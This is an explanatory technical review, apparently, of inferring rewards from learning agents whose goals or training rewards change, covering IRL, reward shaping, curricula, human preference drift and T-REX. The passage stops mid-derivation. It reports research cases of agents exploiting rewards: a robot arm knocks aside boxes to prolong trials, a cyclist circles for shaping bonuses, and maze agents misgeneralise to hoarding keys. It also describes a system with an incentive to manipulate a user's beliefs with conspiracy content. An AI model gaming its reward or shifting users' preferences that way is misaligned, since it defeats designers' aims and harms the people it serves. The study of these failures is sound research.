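# Learners whose goals change during training, and what their improvement shows about what they want

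## What an observer sees when a learner improves

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring which reward an agent pursues from a record of what it does. A reward is a number that scores each step of behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, and the agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the inverse problem for behaviour that is already optimal. IRL is useful when people can show what they want more easily than they can write it as a formula. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application. A team working on Google Maps fitted a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the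 routes it then recommended were 16 to 24% better on the team's measure of quality.

The usual methods for inferring an agent's preferences from its behavior assume that it already acts well, or nearly so. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that many agents are still learning while someone records them. Their example is a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. A recommendation system that treated each early choice as a settled preference would misjudge this viewer's tastes.

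Here, the learner is the agent under training, and the observer is whoever tries to infer the learner's reward from its behaviour without seeing that reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) uses the same terms. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) instead uses "learner" for the party that watches, so readers need to check which meaning each paper uses.

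### One robot, two kinds of item

Take a robot on a floor divided into squares. Items of kind A lie on some squares and items of kind B on others, and the robot picks up whatever it rolls onto. The *state* is everything that matters for what happens next: where the robot stands and which items remain. The *actions* are the four moves. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action; if the wheels slip one time in ten, that goes into the rule. The reward function attaches a number to each action in each state. For this robot it can be very simple:

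reward for a move = w_A × (number of As picked up) + w_B × (number of Bs picked up)

The two weights, w_A and w_B, fully specify what the robot pursues. Much of the IRL literature uses this form, a weighted sum of features, though usually with more than two features.

Rewards that arrive later count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward by one factor of γ for every step of delay, and the *return* is the discounted total:

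return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot has time to fetch only one item. A B on the next square has a weight of 1 and would add 1 to the return. An A that takes five more moves to reach has a weight of 1.5 and would add 1.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.89. The robot does better to take the B, even though its reward function gives A a higher weight. An observer who only counted items would wrongly conclude that the robot values B more than A, so IRL methods account for the environment as well as the choices.

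The states, actions, transition rule, reward function and discount factor make up a *Markov decision process*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with the highest expected return. Q(s, a) is the expected return of a robot that takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards.

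### From behaviour back to reward

The observer has the record of states and actions and, in the standard set-up, knows the transition rule, but does not see the rewards. Kang (2026) remarks in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that the problem is an inverse one because the rewards are missing. The task is to find the reward function that best explains the record.

There is always a trivial answer, which is that both weights are zero. Every policy then earns a return of zero, so whatever the robot did was optimal. Other rewards also fit equally well. For example, multiplying both weights by ten leaves the best policy unchanged. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the same policy optimal. They proposed heuristics that favour rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. These heuristics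 rule out the zero reward and select one candidate from the set, but they provide no evidence that the selected reward is the right one.

A different way to exclude the zero reward is to stop assuming perfect choice. The Boltzmann model, also known as the noisily rational model, makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent in s. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows without limit it always takes the best action. With only two options the formula depends on nothing but β times the difference between their values. If A is worth 1 more than B, a robot with β = 1 takes A 73% of the time and a robot with β = 3 takes it 95% of the time. Under a zero reward the model predicts a coin toss, so a robot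 that takes A in 95 trials out of 100 is now strong evidence against a zero reward.

Researchers derive this formula in several ways. Economists assume that the agent always takes the best option, but that small influences the observer cannot see shift the values from one choice to the next. Machine learning researchers add a bonus for randomness to the reward. Kang proves that these two accounts, suitably scaled, predict exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of data on states and actions could distinguish them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) starts instead from an agent that accepts an outcome somewhat worse than the best, and shows that the Boltzmann distribution is the one that requires the fewest further assumptions. In this derivation β falls as the agent tolerates a larger shortfall, which makes β a natural stand-in for skill. Other models of noisy choice exist, and *Beyond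 Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) urges researchers to look for alternatives, but the Boltzmann model remains in general use because it is convenient.

Noise in the choices does not remove the ambiguity, because halving β and doubling the weights leaves every choice probability unchanged. Rawat and Rust give a more striking case, in which β = 1 and the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it. The exponentials of these rewards sum to one in every state, so the future has zero value in every state of the model, and the predicted policy is exactly the observed one. Yet the reward is little more than a restatement of the habits it is supposed to explain, and it will generally predict the wrong moves if a new wall is put up on the robot's floor.

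Kang sets out the known result that, for a fixed environment, discount factor and noise level, two rewards produce the same Boltzmann behaviour exactly when they differ by a potential-based shaping term, an addition computed from a function of the state that leaves the best policy unchanged. Watching the same agent in a second environment helps resolve this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust report a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different transition rules determines the reward up to a constant. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that choose the environments in which to watch the expert, because collecting demonstrations often takes more resources than rearranging the environment. This approach works only if the same reward underlies the behaviour in both environments, which is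 easy to accept for an expert who performs twice in an afternoon but less obvious for a learner recorded in different months of training.

### Training reward, learner's goal, inferred reward

So far "the reward" has covered three things, and with an expert the difference seldom matters. With a learner it does.

The *training reward* is what the training process rewards at a given stage. The *learner's goal* is the reward function that best predicts the learner's choices, including choices in situations it never trained in. The *inferred reward* is the observer's estimate of that goal. An engineer can read the training reward from the code but has to infer the learner's goal from behaviour, because training on a reward does not guarantee that the learner will pursue it.

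*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a case much like the robot's floor. The researchers trained agents in mazes that contained keys and chests. The agents earned a reward for opening a chest, which used up a key, but not for picking up keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that grabbed every key did well. When the researchers tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were now useless. The training reward was for opening chests, but a reward for collecting keys and occasionally visiting a chest predicts the behaviour better. An observer with recordings from only the training mazes could have inferred either reward, because both fit what the agents did there.

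These agents still moved through the maze efficiently and could open chests, so they had not lost their competence. Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the learner keeps the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal. A learner can therefore be skilled without pursuing the intended goal, so an observer needs evidence about both its skill and its goal.

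Saying that a neural network has a goal, as defined here, requires that some reward function predict its choices reasonably well, which may not be the case. It implies nothing about inner experience or explicit plans. Brown and Young (2026) tested this requirement in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to reach a single coloured shape in a maze, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded over 100 episodes which one it reached first. They gave every object a score, so that the difference between two scores determined the odds of choosing one over the other, as in the Boltzmann model. Scores fitted on some pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the held-out pairs, even though nothing in training had required the agents to be consistent about such pairs. For simple learners like these, at least, attributing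 a goal helps predict what they will choose.

### Two ways for a score to rise

A policy that changes over time is *non-stationary*. Every learner has a non-stationary policy, since learning means changing how one acts. The policy may change because the learner gets better at pursuing the same goal, because the goal has changed, or for both reasons.

In a simpler version of the robot's task, each trial has an A on one neighbouring square and a B on another, and the trial ends when the robot takes one of them. The training reward is 1 for an A and 0 for a B, so the average score is the share of trials in which the robot takes the A. The table compares two robots. One has a constant goal and a rising β. The other chooses with the same reliability throughout, but the weight it gives to B falls from 1 to 0. The last column shows what each robot would do in a trial that nobody ran, with a B on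 one side and an empty square on the other.

| Robot and moment | β | w_A | w_B | Takes A rather than B | Takes B rather than nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing skill, early | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Growing skill, middle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 50% |
| Growing skill, late | 3 | 1 | 0 | 95% | 50% |
| Changing goal, early | 3 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 95% |
| Changing goal, middle | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 73% | 88% |
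| Changing goal, late | 3 | 1 | 0 | 95% | 50% |

The two robots have the same scores at every moment and are identical by the end, but their histories differ. The first robot began by choosing at random, while the second was competent from the start. Early in training, the second robot split its choices evenly only because it valued the two items equally. If it had been offered a B on its own, it would have taken it 95% of the time, even though training gave no reward for a B.

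An observer who assumes the wrong β can mistake improvement for a change of goal. Suppose an observer watches the first robot but takes β to be 3 from the beginning, as one might with an expert. The observer would then infer from the middle row that the robot gives B two-thirds of the weight of A, and from the whole sequence that its goal changed, though it did not. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds, by theory and experiment, that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the accuracy of the inferred reward, and that estimating β from the data helps to avoid this. With a learner, β may also have to vary over time.

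The second robot may also have wanted whatever the training reward favors all along, and taken a while to discover that a B is worth nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model some of their learners this way. They point out that Boltzmann rationality "is not itself a model of learning or exploration", so they add the assumption that the learner chooses noisily by its current estimate of the reward, and that this estimate converges on a true reward that never changes. On their account the second robot learned something, whereas by the definition used here its goal changed, because a different reward function now predicts its choices. The disagreement is partly about words, but under either description an observer needs the early weights to predict what the early robot will do with a lone B.

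Strictly speaking, the observer sees only changes in behaviour. Calling a change an improvement requires a yardstick, such as the training reward, if somebody has disclosed it, a count of As, or just the presumption that a learner does better later than earlier. Each yardstick assumes something about what the learner is after, which is what the observer set out to discover.

An observer who watches a learner progress from novice to expert may treat the whole sequence as evidence for one reward. Methods that infer a reward from successive policy updates do this by assuming that the learner pursues a single reward throughout, so that each improvement is a further clue to it. A more cautious approach allows the inferred reward to differ from one part of training to another, because the training reward, or what a person wants, may have changed. Brown and Young's experiments suggest a third possibility,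 that a learner's goal depends on its whole training history and may match neither the current training reward nor any single reward that fits the entire record.

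## How curricula, shaping schedules and people change the objective

Training rewards can change when engineers divide training into stages or add temporary bonuses, or when the people who supply a reward judge differently from one month to the next. Many of these changes alter the numbers a learner receives without altering what it should do. Here, a change of reward counts as a change of objective if it changes the best policy in the same environment, so that some state has a different best action. Doubling only the weight on B, for example, may do this. A change of objective does not necessarily change the learner's own goal.

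### Curricula

A curriculum is a sequence of training tasks, usually ordered from easy to hard, and it can leave the reward unchanged. *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning* (Anca, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2017 method by Florensa and colleagues that varies the learner's starting positions during training. For example, the robot that collects items could start one square from an A and, weeks later, start across the room. The best move from each square stays the same because it depends on the reward, the discount factor and the transition rule, not on where the trial began. The record does change, because early trials show the robot only near an A.

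A harder environment can change the best policy even though the reward stays the same. If the wheels slip more often at a later stage, the robot may do better by taking a longer route that avoids a staircase. An observer who knows about the slipping can allow for it.

Other curricula change what earns reward. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, first train simulated robots on the task alone and then phase in terms for qualities such as smooth movement and low effort:

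reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

The weight w stays at 0 until the average task reward levels off, then rises gradually to a target value. The delay helps because a robot penalized for effort from the start may learn to stand still and never discover how to do the task. The objective changes as w rises, since a fast, jerky reach can be best at w = 0 and a gentler one at w = 0.25. On four robot-arm tasks with a target weight of 0.25, robots that followed the curriculum succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% for robots trained on the full reward throughout, even though both groups finished training on the same reward.

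Anca and colleagues also ran a reward-changing curriculum in which a simulated robot arm had to stack three boxes. At first, the arm earned a reward only for placing the red box correctly. Once it succeeded in 90% of trials, the curriculum added a reward for a second box, and later for a third. Placing the red box still earned a reward, so the new objective added to the old one without reversing it.

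In the first version, the boxes had a fixed order, and the researchers set the inputs for inactive boxes to zero. The arm learned to place the red box but failed even at that once the second box became active. Anca and colleagues attribute the failure to a shift in the inputs, because some that had always been zero now contained positions, which the network had never trained on. An observer who only counted placements might have inferred instead that the learner no longer valued the red box.

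This cannot be the whole explanation, because supplying all the positions from the start did not help while the order stayed fixed. Accuracy in both versions was still 0% after 30 billion steps. Randomizing the order on every trial raised accuracy to 90% after 21.5 billion steps. That result fits the researchers' broader hypothesis that an ordinary network does not apply what it has learned about one box to another. It also suggests that the early collapse was a loss of skill rather than of interest in the red box.

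The same laboratory saw odd behaviour with the opposite cause when it lengthened the time limits from stage to stage. With two boxes active, the arm placed the first correctly, then used the second to push it aside. This delayed the end of the trial and the negative rewards at the start of the next. Here the arm was competently pursuing its training reward, which favoured something the designers did not want. They increased the bonus for completing each step, but when they set it too high, the arm threw boxes towards their targets without building a tower.

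### Shaping schedules

Reward shaping adds rewards to guide a learner that would otherwise wait a long time for its first success. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) cites a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. The cyclist earned a bonus for approaching the goal and lost nothing for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

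Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might be higher closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the usual reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a journey through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total of these extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

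The term γΦ(s₁) occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on along the journey. The sum telescopes. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The learner therefore gains or loses the same amount whichever route it takes from s₀, and the value of each action becomes

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in s, so the best action stays the best. For the same reason, an observer cannot detect a shaping term in the choices of a settled Boltzmann agent. Without discounting, the cyclist would gain one point for moving from potential 1 to potential 2 and lose it on the way back, so circling would earn nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

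Shaping can change which behavior is best when trials end, because the shaping rewards sum to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) after N steps, and the final state s_N depends on what the learner did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting potential of zero, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the exit with no reward of its own scores higher whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting the potential to zero wherever a trial stops, including when time runs out, removes the problem.

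Designers often revise the potentials as training proceeds, and some researchers believed that a learner could not settle until the potentials had done so. Devlin and Kudenko proved otherwise. They let the potential depend on time as well:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the moment the learner arrived in s and t′ the moment it arrives in s′. The sum telescopes as before, provided that the learner loses on leaving a state exactly the potential it gained on entering. If the designer revises Φ in between and subtracts the new number, the terms no longer cancel.

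To test the proof, Devlin and Kudenko trained agents in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. One group received a new random potential between 0 and 50 at every step. Another received random potentials that tended to be larger further from the exit. Both groups learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than agents without shaping. This kind of shaping changes how an agent explores and behaves during training, but not which policy is best. When several agents learn together, it can also change which stable outcome they reach. In a coordination game with several such outcomes, unshaped pairs found the best one less than 10% of the time. Pairs with random shaping found it more often, although the set of stable outcomes was the same.

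A bonus that is not potential-based does change the objective as the designer phases it out. Suppose that route A gives a task reward of 1 and route B gives only a bonus of 2c, where c falls from 1 to 0 during training. B is better at first, the two are equal at c = 0.5, and A is better after that. A learner that follows the current reward with a constant reliability of β = 3 takes A 5% of the time at the start, 50% at the midpoint and 95% at the end. On a chart of task reward, this looks like growing skill, as it did with the robot whose weight on B fell.

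A potential-based bonus would have avoided the switch. The designer could give a potential of 2c to a square halfway along B and zero to all others. Without discounting, the learner would gain 2c on entering that square and lose 2c on leaving it, so the total reward on route B would be zero and A would be best for every value of c.

### People

A person may be the learner an observer is watching, or may supply the reward that an artificial learner trains on. In either role, they can appear to want something new without having changed their mind.

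**Discovering fixed tastes.** Like the film viewer who settles on thrillers, a person may choose differently with experience while their tastes stay the same. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) illustrates why this can help an observer infer those tastes. In a simple example, two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. Someone who knows that the choice of button makes no difference presses either one, so their choices don't show which fruit they prefer. Someone who is still learning reveals their preference, because they tend to press the same button again after getting the fruit they like and to switch after getting the other.

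This works only if the observer allows for learning. In a simulated grid world with 25 possible rewards, an observer who wrongly assumed a constant policy gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4% expected by chance, even after 181 trials. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) describes the same problem for a robot that acts on the choices of a person who is still learning. It adds that a person who learns better alone is not always a better partner for the robot, because some strategies that do badly in isolation communicate preferences well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a broader class of "no-regret" learners, whose average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring these learners' rewards and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

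Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that preferences shift with age, circumstances and even the act of choosing. Adolescents give more weight to novelty and peer approval, while older people give more to emotionally meaningful relationships. People also often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preference was weak or uncertain beforehand. When preferences shift in these ways, the reward itself changes, and so does the best policy if the new preferences rank the available options differently.

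Some of the reversals that Kanwal and Tran describe can happen without a change of taste. People often plan to wait for a larger reward and then take the smaller one when it becomes available. One common model divides the value of a reward by 1 plus the delay in days. Under this model, a reward of 100 due in 30 days is worth 3.23 now and a reward of 110 due in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait. Thirty days later, the smaller reward is worth 100 and the larger one, still a day away, is worth 55, so the person takes the smaller one. The rule and the amounts of money are the same both times. An observer who assumes an ordinary discount factor, which never produces such reversals, would have to explain this one as a change in the person's reward function.

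Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human judgements collected over a long period. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) mentions a method by Son and colleagues that gives older judgements exponentially less weight. This helps if people's tastes have changed, but otherwise it discounts good evidence.

A trainer with one unchanging aim may still rate the same action differently as the learner's skill changes. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a target quickly without crossing certain squares. For two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same passable route, and participants rated each step from −50 to 50. On average, they rated the first step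 of that round positively only when it improved on the dog's earlier behaviour. It earned 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after passable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues model such ratings with the *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s). This is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the learner's current policy, minus the expected return from following that policy from the start. Suppose that three actions lead to returns of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of 1 if the learner always takes the worst action, but −1 once the learner always takes the best. The best action then has an advantage of zero, so in this model people stop praising it.

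The advantage is also the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the task reward plus a potential-based term with V as the potential. Ratings of this form therefore leave the best policy unchanged as long as the trainer compares the learner with the same baseline. Problems arise when a learner combines ratings from different periods as if they all measured one fixed reward. An earlier method, TAMER, does this, and MacGlashan and colleagues report that it can unlearn a behaviour when the trainer's praise tapers off. Their own algorithm, COACH, uses each rating directly to adjust the current policy. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges.

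A system that learns from people may also change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to include the person's state of mind, θ. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions affect which θ comes next.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but exposure turns him into a believer who rates each further exposure at 100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, it recovers the initial loss at the second step and comes out ahead from the third. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids this outcome if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a believer, the system has a reason to keep him one and to convert him back if he changes his mind.

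No policy is best for both versions of Bob, so somebody has to decide whose judgement counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. One, for example, requires that every possible version of the person find the system at least as good as no system. In Bob's case, the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing.

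Influence does not require an incentive to manipulate. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose circumstances slowly change and whose values adapt. Each person has an assistant that keeps a moving average of their past values and pulls them towards it. If conditions drift at a constant rate, and other people's influence is left aside, the person's values trail behind by

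drift per step × (a + m) / (m × l)

where a is the strength of the pull, m is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the person, and l is how quickly the person adapts. With the default settings of m = 0.1 and l = 0.05, the person lags by 20 steps' worth of drift without any pull and by 40 with a pull of 0.1. The gap between the person and the assistant's picture of them is the same in both cases, so the person has no growing mismatch to notice. In simulations, a stronger pull also slowed recovery from sudden shocks. Tomašev and colleagues assume the pull and do not measure it, so these figures show how such a lag could arise, not how large it is in practice.

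| Source | What changes | Does the best policy change? |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum of starting positions | The states in which the learner trains | No |
| Curriculum of difficulty | The environment or the time limit | It can, even under the same reward |
| Curriculum of rewards | Which outcomes earn reward | Yes, if the new terms rank actions differently |
| Potential-based shaping, fixed or time-varying | Exploration and speed of learning | No, if potentials cancel along the way and are zero at the end |
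| Phased-out bonus of another form | The balance between bonus and task reward | Yes, if the bonus ever outweighs the task reward |
| Person discovering fixed tastes | The person's knowledge of those tastes | No |
| Person whose tastes change | The person's reward | Yes, if the new tastes rank options differently |
| Feedback that depends on current skill | The size and sign of the ratings | No, if the trainer's aim stays the same |
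| Tastes that the system influences | The person's reward, in response to the system | It depends on which version of the person judges |

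## The view that improvement reveals one fixed reward

Many training runs use the same reward from beginning to end, and several of the changes described above leave the best policy unchanged. In these cases, an observer can reasonably assume that the learner pursues one reward throughout. Its early mistakes, corrections and later successes are then all evidence about that reward, and an observer who uses only the final, skilled behaviour discards much of that evidence.

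An expert's record covers few situations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* gives the example of a driver learning a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an experienced driver would avoid. By watching what the novice does in them, and what changes on later laps, an observer can work out which states are bad as well as which are good. Improvement also rules out the zero reward, under which no policy is better than any other. And because the record shows how behavior was changing, an observer may be able to infer the learner's goal even if the learner never reached it.

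### What a learner gives away

The two buttons that deliver an apple or a banana at random are the extreme case of a set-up that Giles and Chan analyse, in which one button delivers an apple with probability 1 − ε and a banana otherwise, and the other does the reverse. Suppose a person values the fruit they like at 1 and the other at −1, and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. If they know the odds, they press the better button 83% of the time when ε is 0.1, 60% of the time when it is 0.4, and 50% of the time when it is 0.5. As the buttons become less reliable, the person's choices provide less evidence of their tastes.

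A novice starts out knowing nothing and values each button according to the fruit it last delivered. They press the same button again 73% of the time after a fruit they like and 27% of the time after one they dislike, whatever the value of ε. An observer who sees both the presses and the fruit therefore learns more from the informed person when the buttons are reliable, and more from the novice when they are not. Giles and Chan found this crossover when they calculated how much two trials reveal about the person's preference.

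They then built an environment with four states and three actions in which an expert's behaviour doesn't distinguish between four candidate rewards. The candidates were an arbitrary reward and three versions of it, each with a different potential-based shaping term added. All four lead to identical Boltzmann behaviour in an expert, so each keeps its initial probability of 25% however long an observer watches. A learner that starts with all its value estimates at zero behaves differently under the four rewards, because shaping affects the estimates it forms as it learns. With β = 5, the probability that an observer of the learner assigned to the true reward approached 100% within 500 trials.

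Such learners are not always more informative than experts. In a five-by-five grid world, the learner could be more informative at β = 2, but the expert was more informative at β = 10. In small, randomly generated environments, each learner trial gave less information than an expert trial, but the learner's trials gave more in total. The expert kept demonstrating roughly the same good behaviour, while the learner reacted to many different experiences, good and bad.

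The observer has to model the learning to extract this information. The near-chance result mentioned earlier came from 150 runs of the grid world in which the observer assumed a constant policy. The opposite mistake, treating an expert as a learner, hurt inference about as much. When the observer mistook a learner for an expert, the earliest trials were the most misleading, and inference improved as the learner's behaviour became more stable. Giles and Chan think this justifies letting people practise before an experimenter starts recording them.

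Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did much less harm. The researchers varied a parameter λ, which sets how much a learner relies on the rewards that actually followed an action rather than on its own estimates of them. When the true λ was 0.5, observers who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20%, up from an initial 4%. This is encouraging for the approach, since observers will rarely know exactly how a learner learns. But the learners were simulated, and the observers knew their initial estimates and their β.

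### Ranking recordings from worst to best

T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), requires much less knowledge about the learner. It needs only recordings of the states the learner passed through, ranked from worst to best, with no model of how the learner learns and no record of its actions.

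A neural network assigns a reward r̂(s) to every state, and the score R of a recording is the sum of these rewards. For a pair of recordings i and j, the model gives the probability that j is the better one as

P(j better than i) = exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j)))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two whole recordings in place of two actions. Training adjusts the network to minimise the *ranking loss*, the sum of −ln P(j better than i) over all pairs in which j ranks higher. The loss is small when the scores put the recordings in the right order by a clear margin.

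Suppose that three recordings show the item-collecting robot picking up one, three and five As, and two Bs each time. If an A has a weight of 1, the scores of neighbouring recordings differ by 2, and the model gives each of these pairs an 88% chance of being in the observed order. The chance is 98% for the first and last recordings. The ranking doesn't constrain the weight of a B, because the number of Bs never changed.

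The inferred reward also gives a score to recordings nobody has made. One with nine As would score higher than any of the three, so a new agent trained on this reward would try to collect more than five. Most IRL methods instead look for a reward under which the observed behaviour was already close to the best, and an agent trained on such a reward has little reason to do better than the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues describe this as the difference between explaining the demonstrations' ranking and justifying the demonstrations. Extrapolation works if whatever made five As better than three also makes nine better than five.

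Twelve recordings yield only 66 pairs, too few to train a large network. T-REX therefore compares short excerpts and labels the one from the better recording as better. This gives thousands of labeled pairs, though some of the labels are wrong.

For the main test, Brown and colleagues trained agents on eight Atari video games with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and saved checkpoints. They made 12 recordings per game, hid the on-screen score, and ranked the recordings by the points the agents had earned. New agents trained on the inferred rewards beat the best recording in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout they averaged 221 points, against 32 for the best recording. These averages come from the best of three training runs per game, so a typical run may have done worse.

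A high score does not prove that the observer inferred the right reward. In Q\*bert, the new agent scored 32,346 against the best recording's 800, although the inferred reward predicted the true scores of good recordings poorly. The agent had found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which appeared in none of the recordings. The agent did less well in some other games. In Hero, it earned no points, while the best recording had earned 13,235. In Pong, it improved only from −6 to −2, and the inferred reward favoured long games without a decisive result.

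T-REX tolerates some errors in the ranking. Brown and colleagues took nine recordings of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and swapped neighbours in the ranking until a chosen share of the 36 pairs was in the wrong order. Performance held up reasonably well with up to about 15% of pairs wrong. They also asked online workers to judge the Atari recordings. The majority verdicts were right for 59% to 88% of pairs across the games. Agents trained on those verdicts still beat the best recording in five of the eight games, including Beam Rider, where 37% of the pairs were wrong, so the tolerance depends on the task.

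### Ranking by age alone

If the observer can tolerate some errors, they may not need anyone to judge the recordings. *Time-based ranking* treats later behaviour as better than earlier behaviour under the learner's reward. Learners have setbacks, so it will put some pairs in the wrong order, but a learner should improve on average.

Brown and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible: Hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. They trained each robot with PPO, saved a checkpoint after every five updates, and made one recording from each checkpoint. They then gave T-REX only the worst recordings, in sets of different sizes, ordered either by true performance or by age. The table gives the average distance new agents covered.

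| Robot and recordings used | Best recording | New agent, true ranking | New agent, ranking by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
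| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

Ranking the recordings by age alone was enough to beat the best recording in seven of the eight cases, and it did better than the true ranking in four. It failed on the larger Ant set, but the true ranking failed there too, so the age order was not the main cause. These results are the most direct support for the view that improvement reveals a reward, because the observer knew nothing about the learning algorithm, saw no actions or scores, and assumed only that later recordings were better.

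The test had some outside help, though. Brown and colleagues used the true scores to identify the worst recordings and added a standard penalty for effort to the inferred reward when training the new agents.

The reward T-REX infers also depends on how far the learner has progressed. HalfCheetah first learned to crawl and only later tried to move upright. T-REX produced an agent that crawled like the learner, but faster, when given the nine worst recordings, and one with a nearly optimal gait when given the 24 worst. The early recordings showed that going further was better, but they contained little evidence about how best to do it.

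### Recovering the reward from one improvement

An observer who knows how the learner updates its policy can, in principle, infer more from less data. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with two friends, Alice and Bob. Alice learns a traditional Japanese board game by playing against her grandfather. Bob, who speaks no Japanese, watches until Alice can beat her grandfather, then tries to work out the rules well enough to beat them both.

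Jacq and colleagues model the learner as making *soft policy improvements*. It has a current policy, π₁. For every state and action it works out Q₁(s, a), the expected return from taking that action and following π₁ afterwards, including a bonus for keeping its later choices random. A number α sets the size of this bonus. The learner then adopts a new policy:

π₂(a | s) = exp(Q₁(s, a)/α) / Z(s)

This is the Boltzmann formula with 1/α in place of β, and Z(s) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by α gives

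α ln π₂(a | s) = Q₁(s, a) − α ln Z(s)

The observer can estimate the left-hand side from behaviour. It equals the learner's own valuation of each action, up to an amount that depends only on the state. Like a shaping term, this amount therefore doesn't affect which action the learner chooses.

To get from values to rewards, the observer subtracts the discounted value of what comes next. The learner calculated that value on the assumption that it would go on following π₁, so the old policy enters the result:

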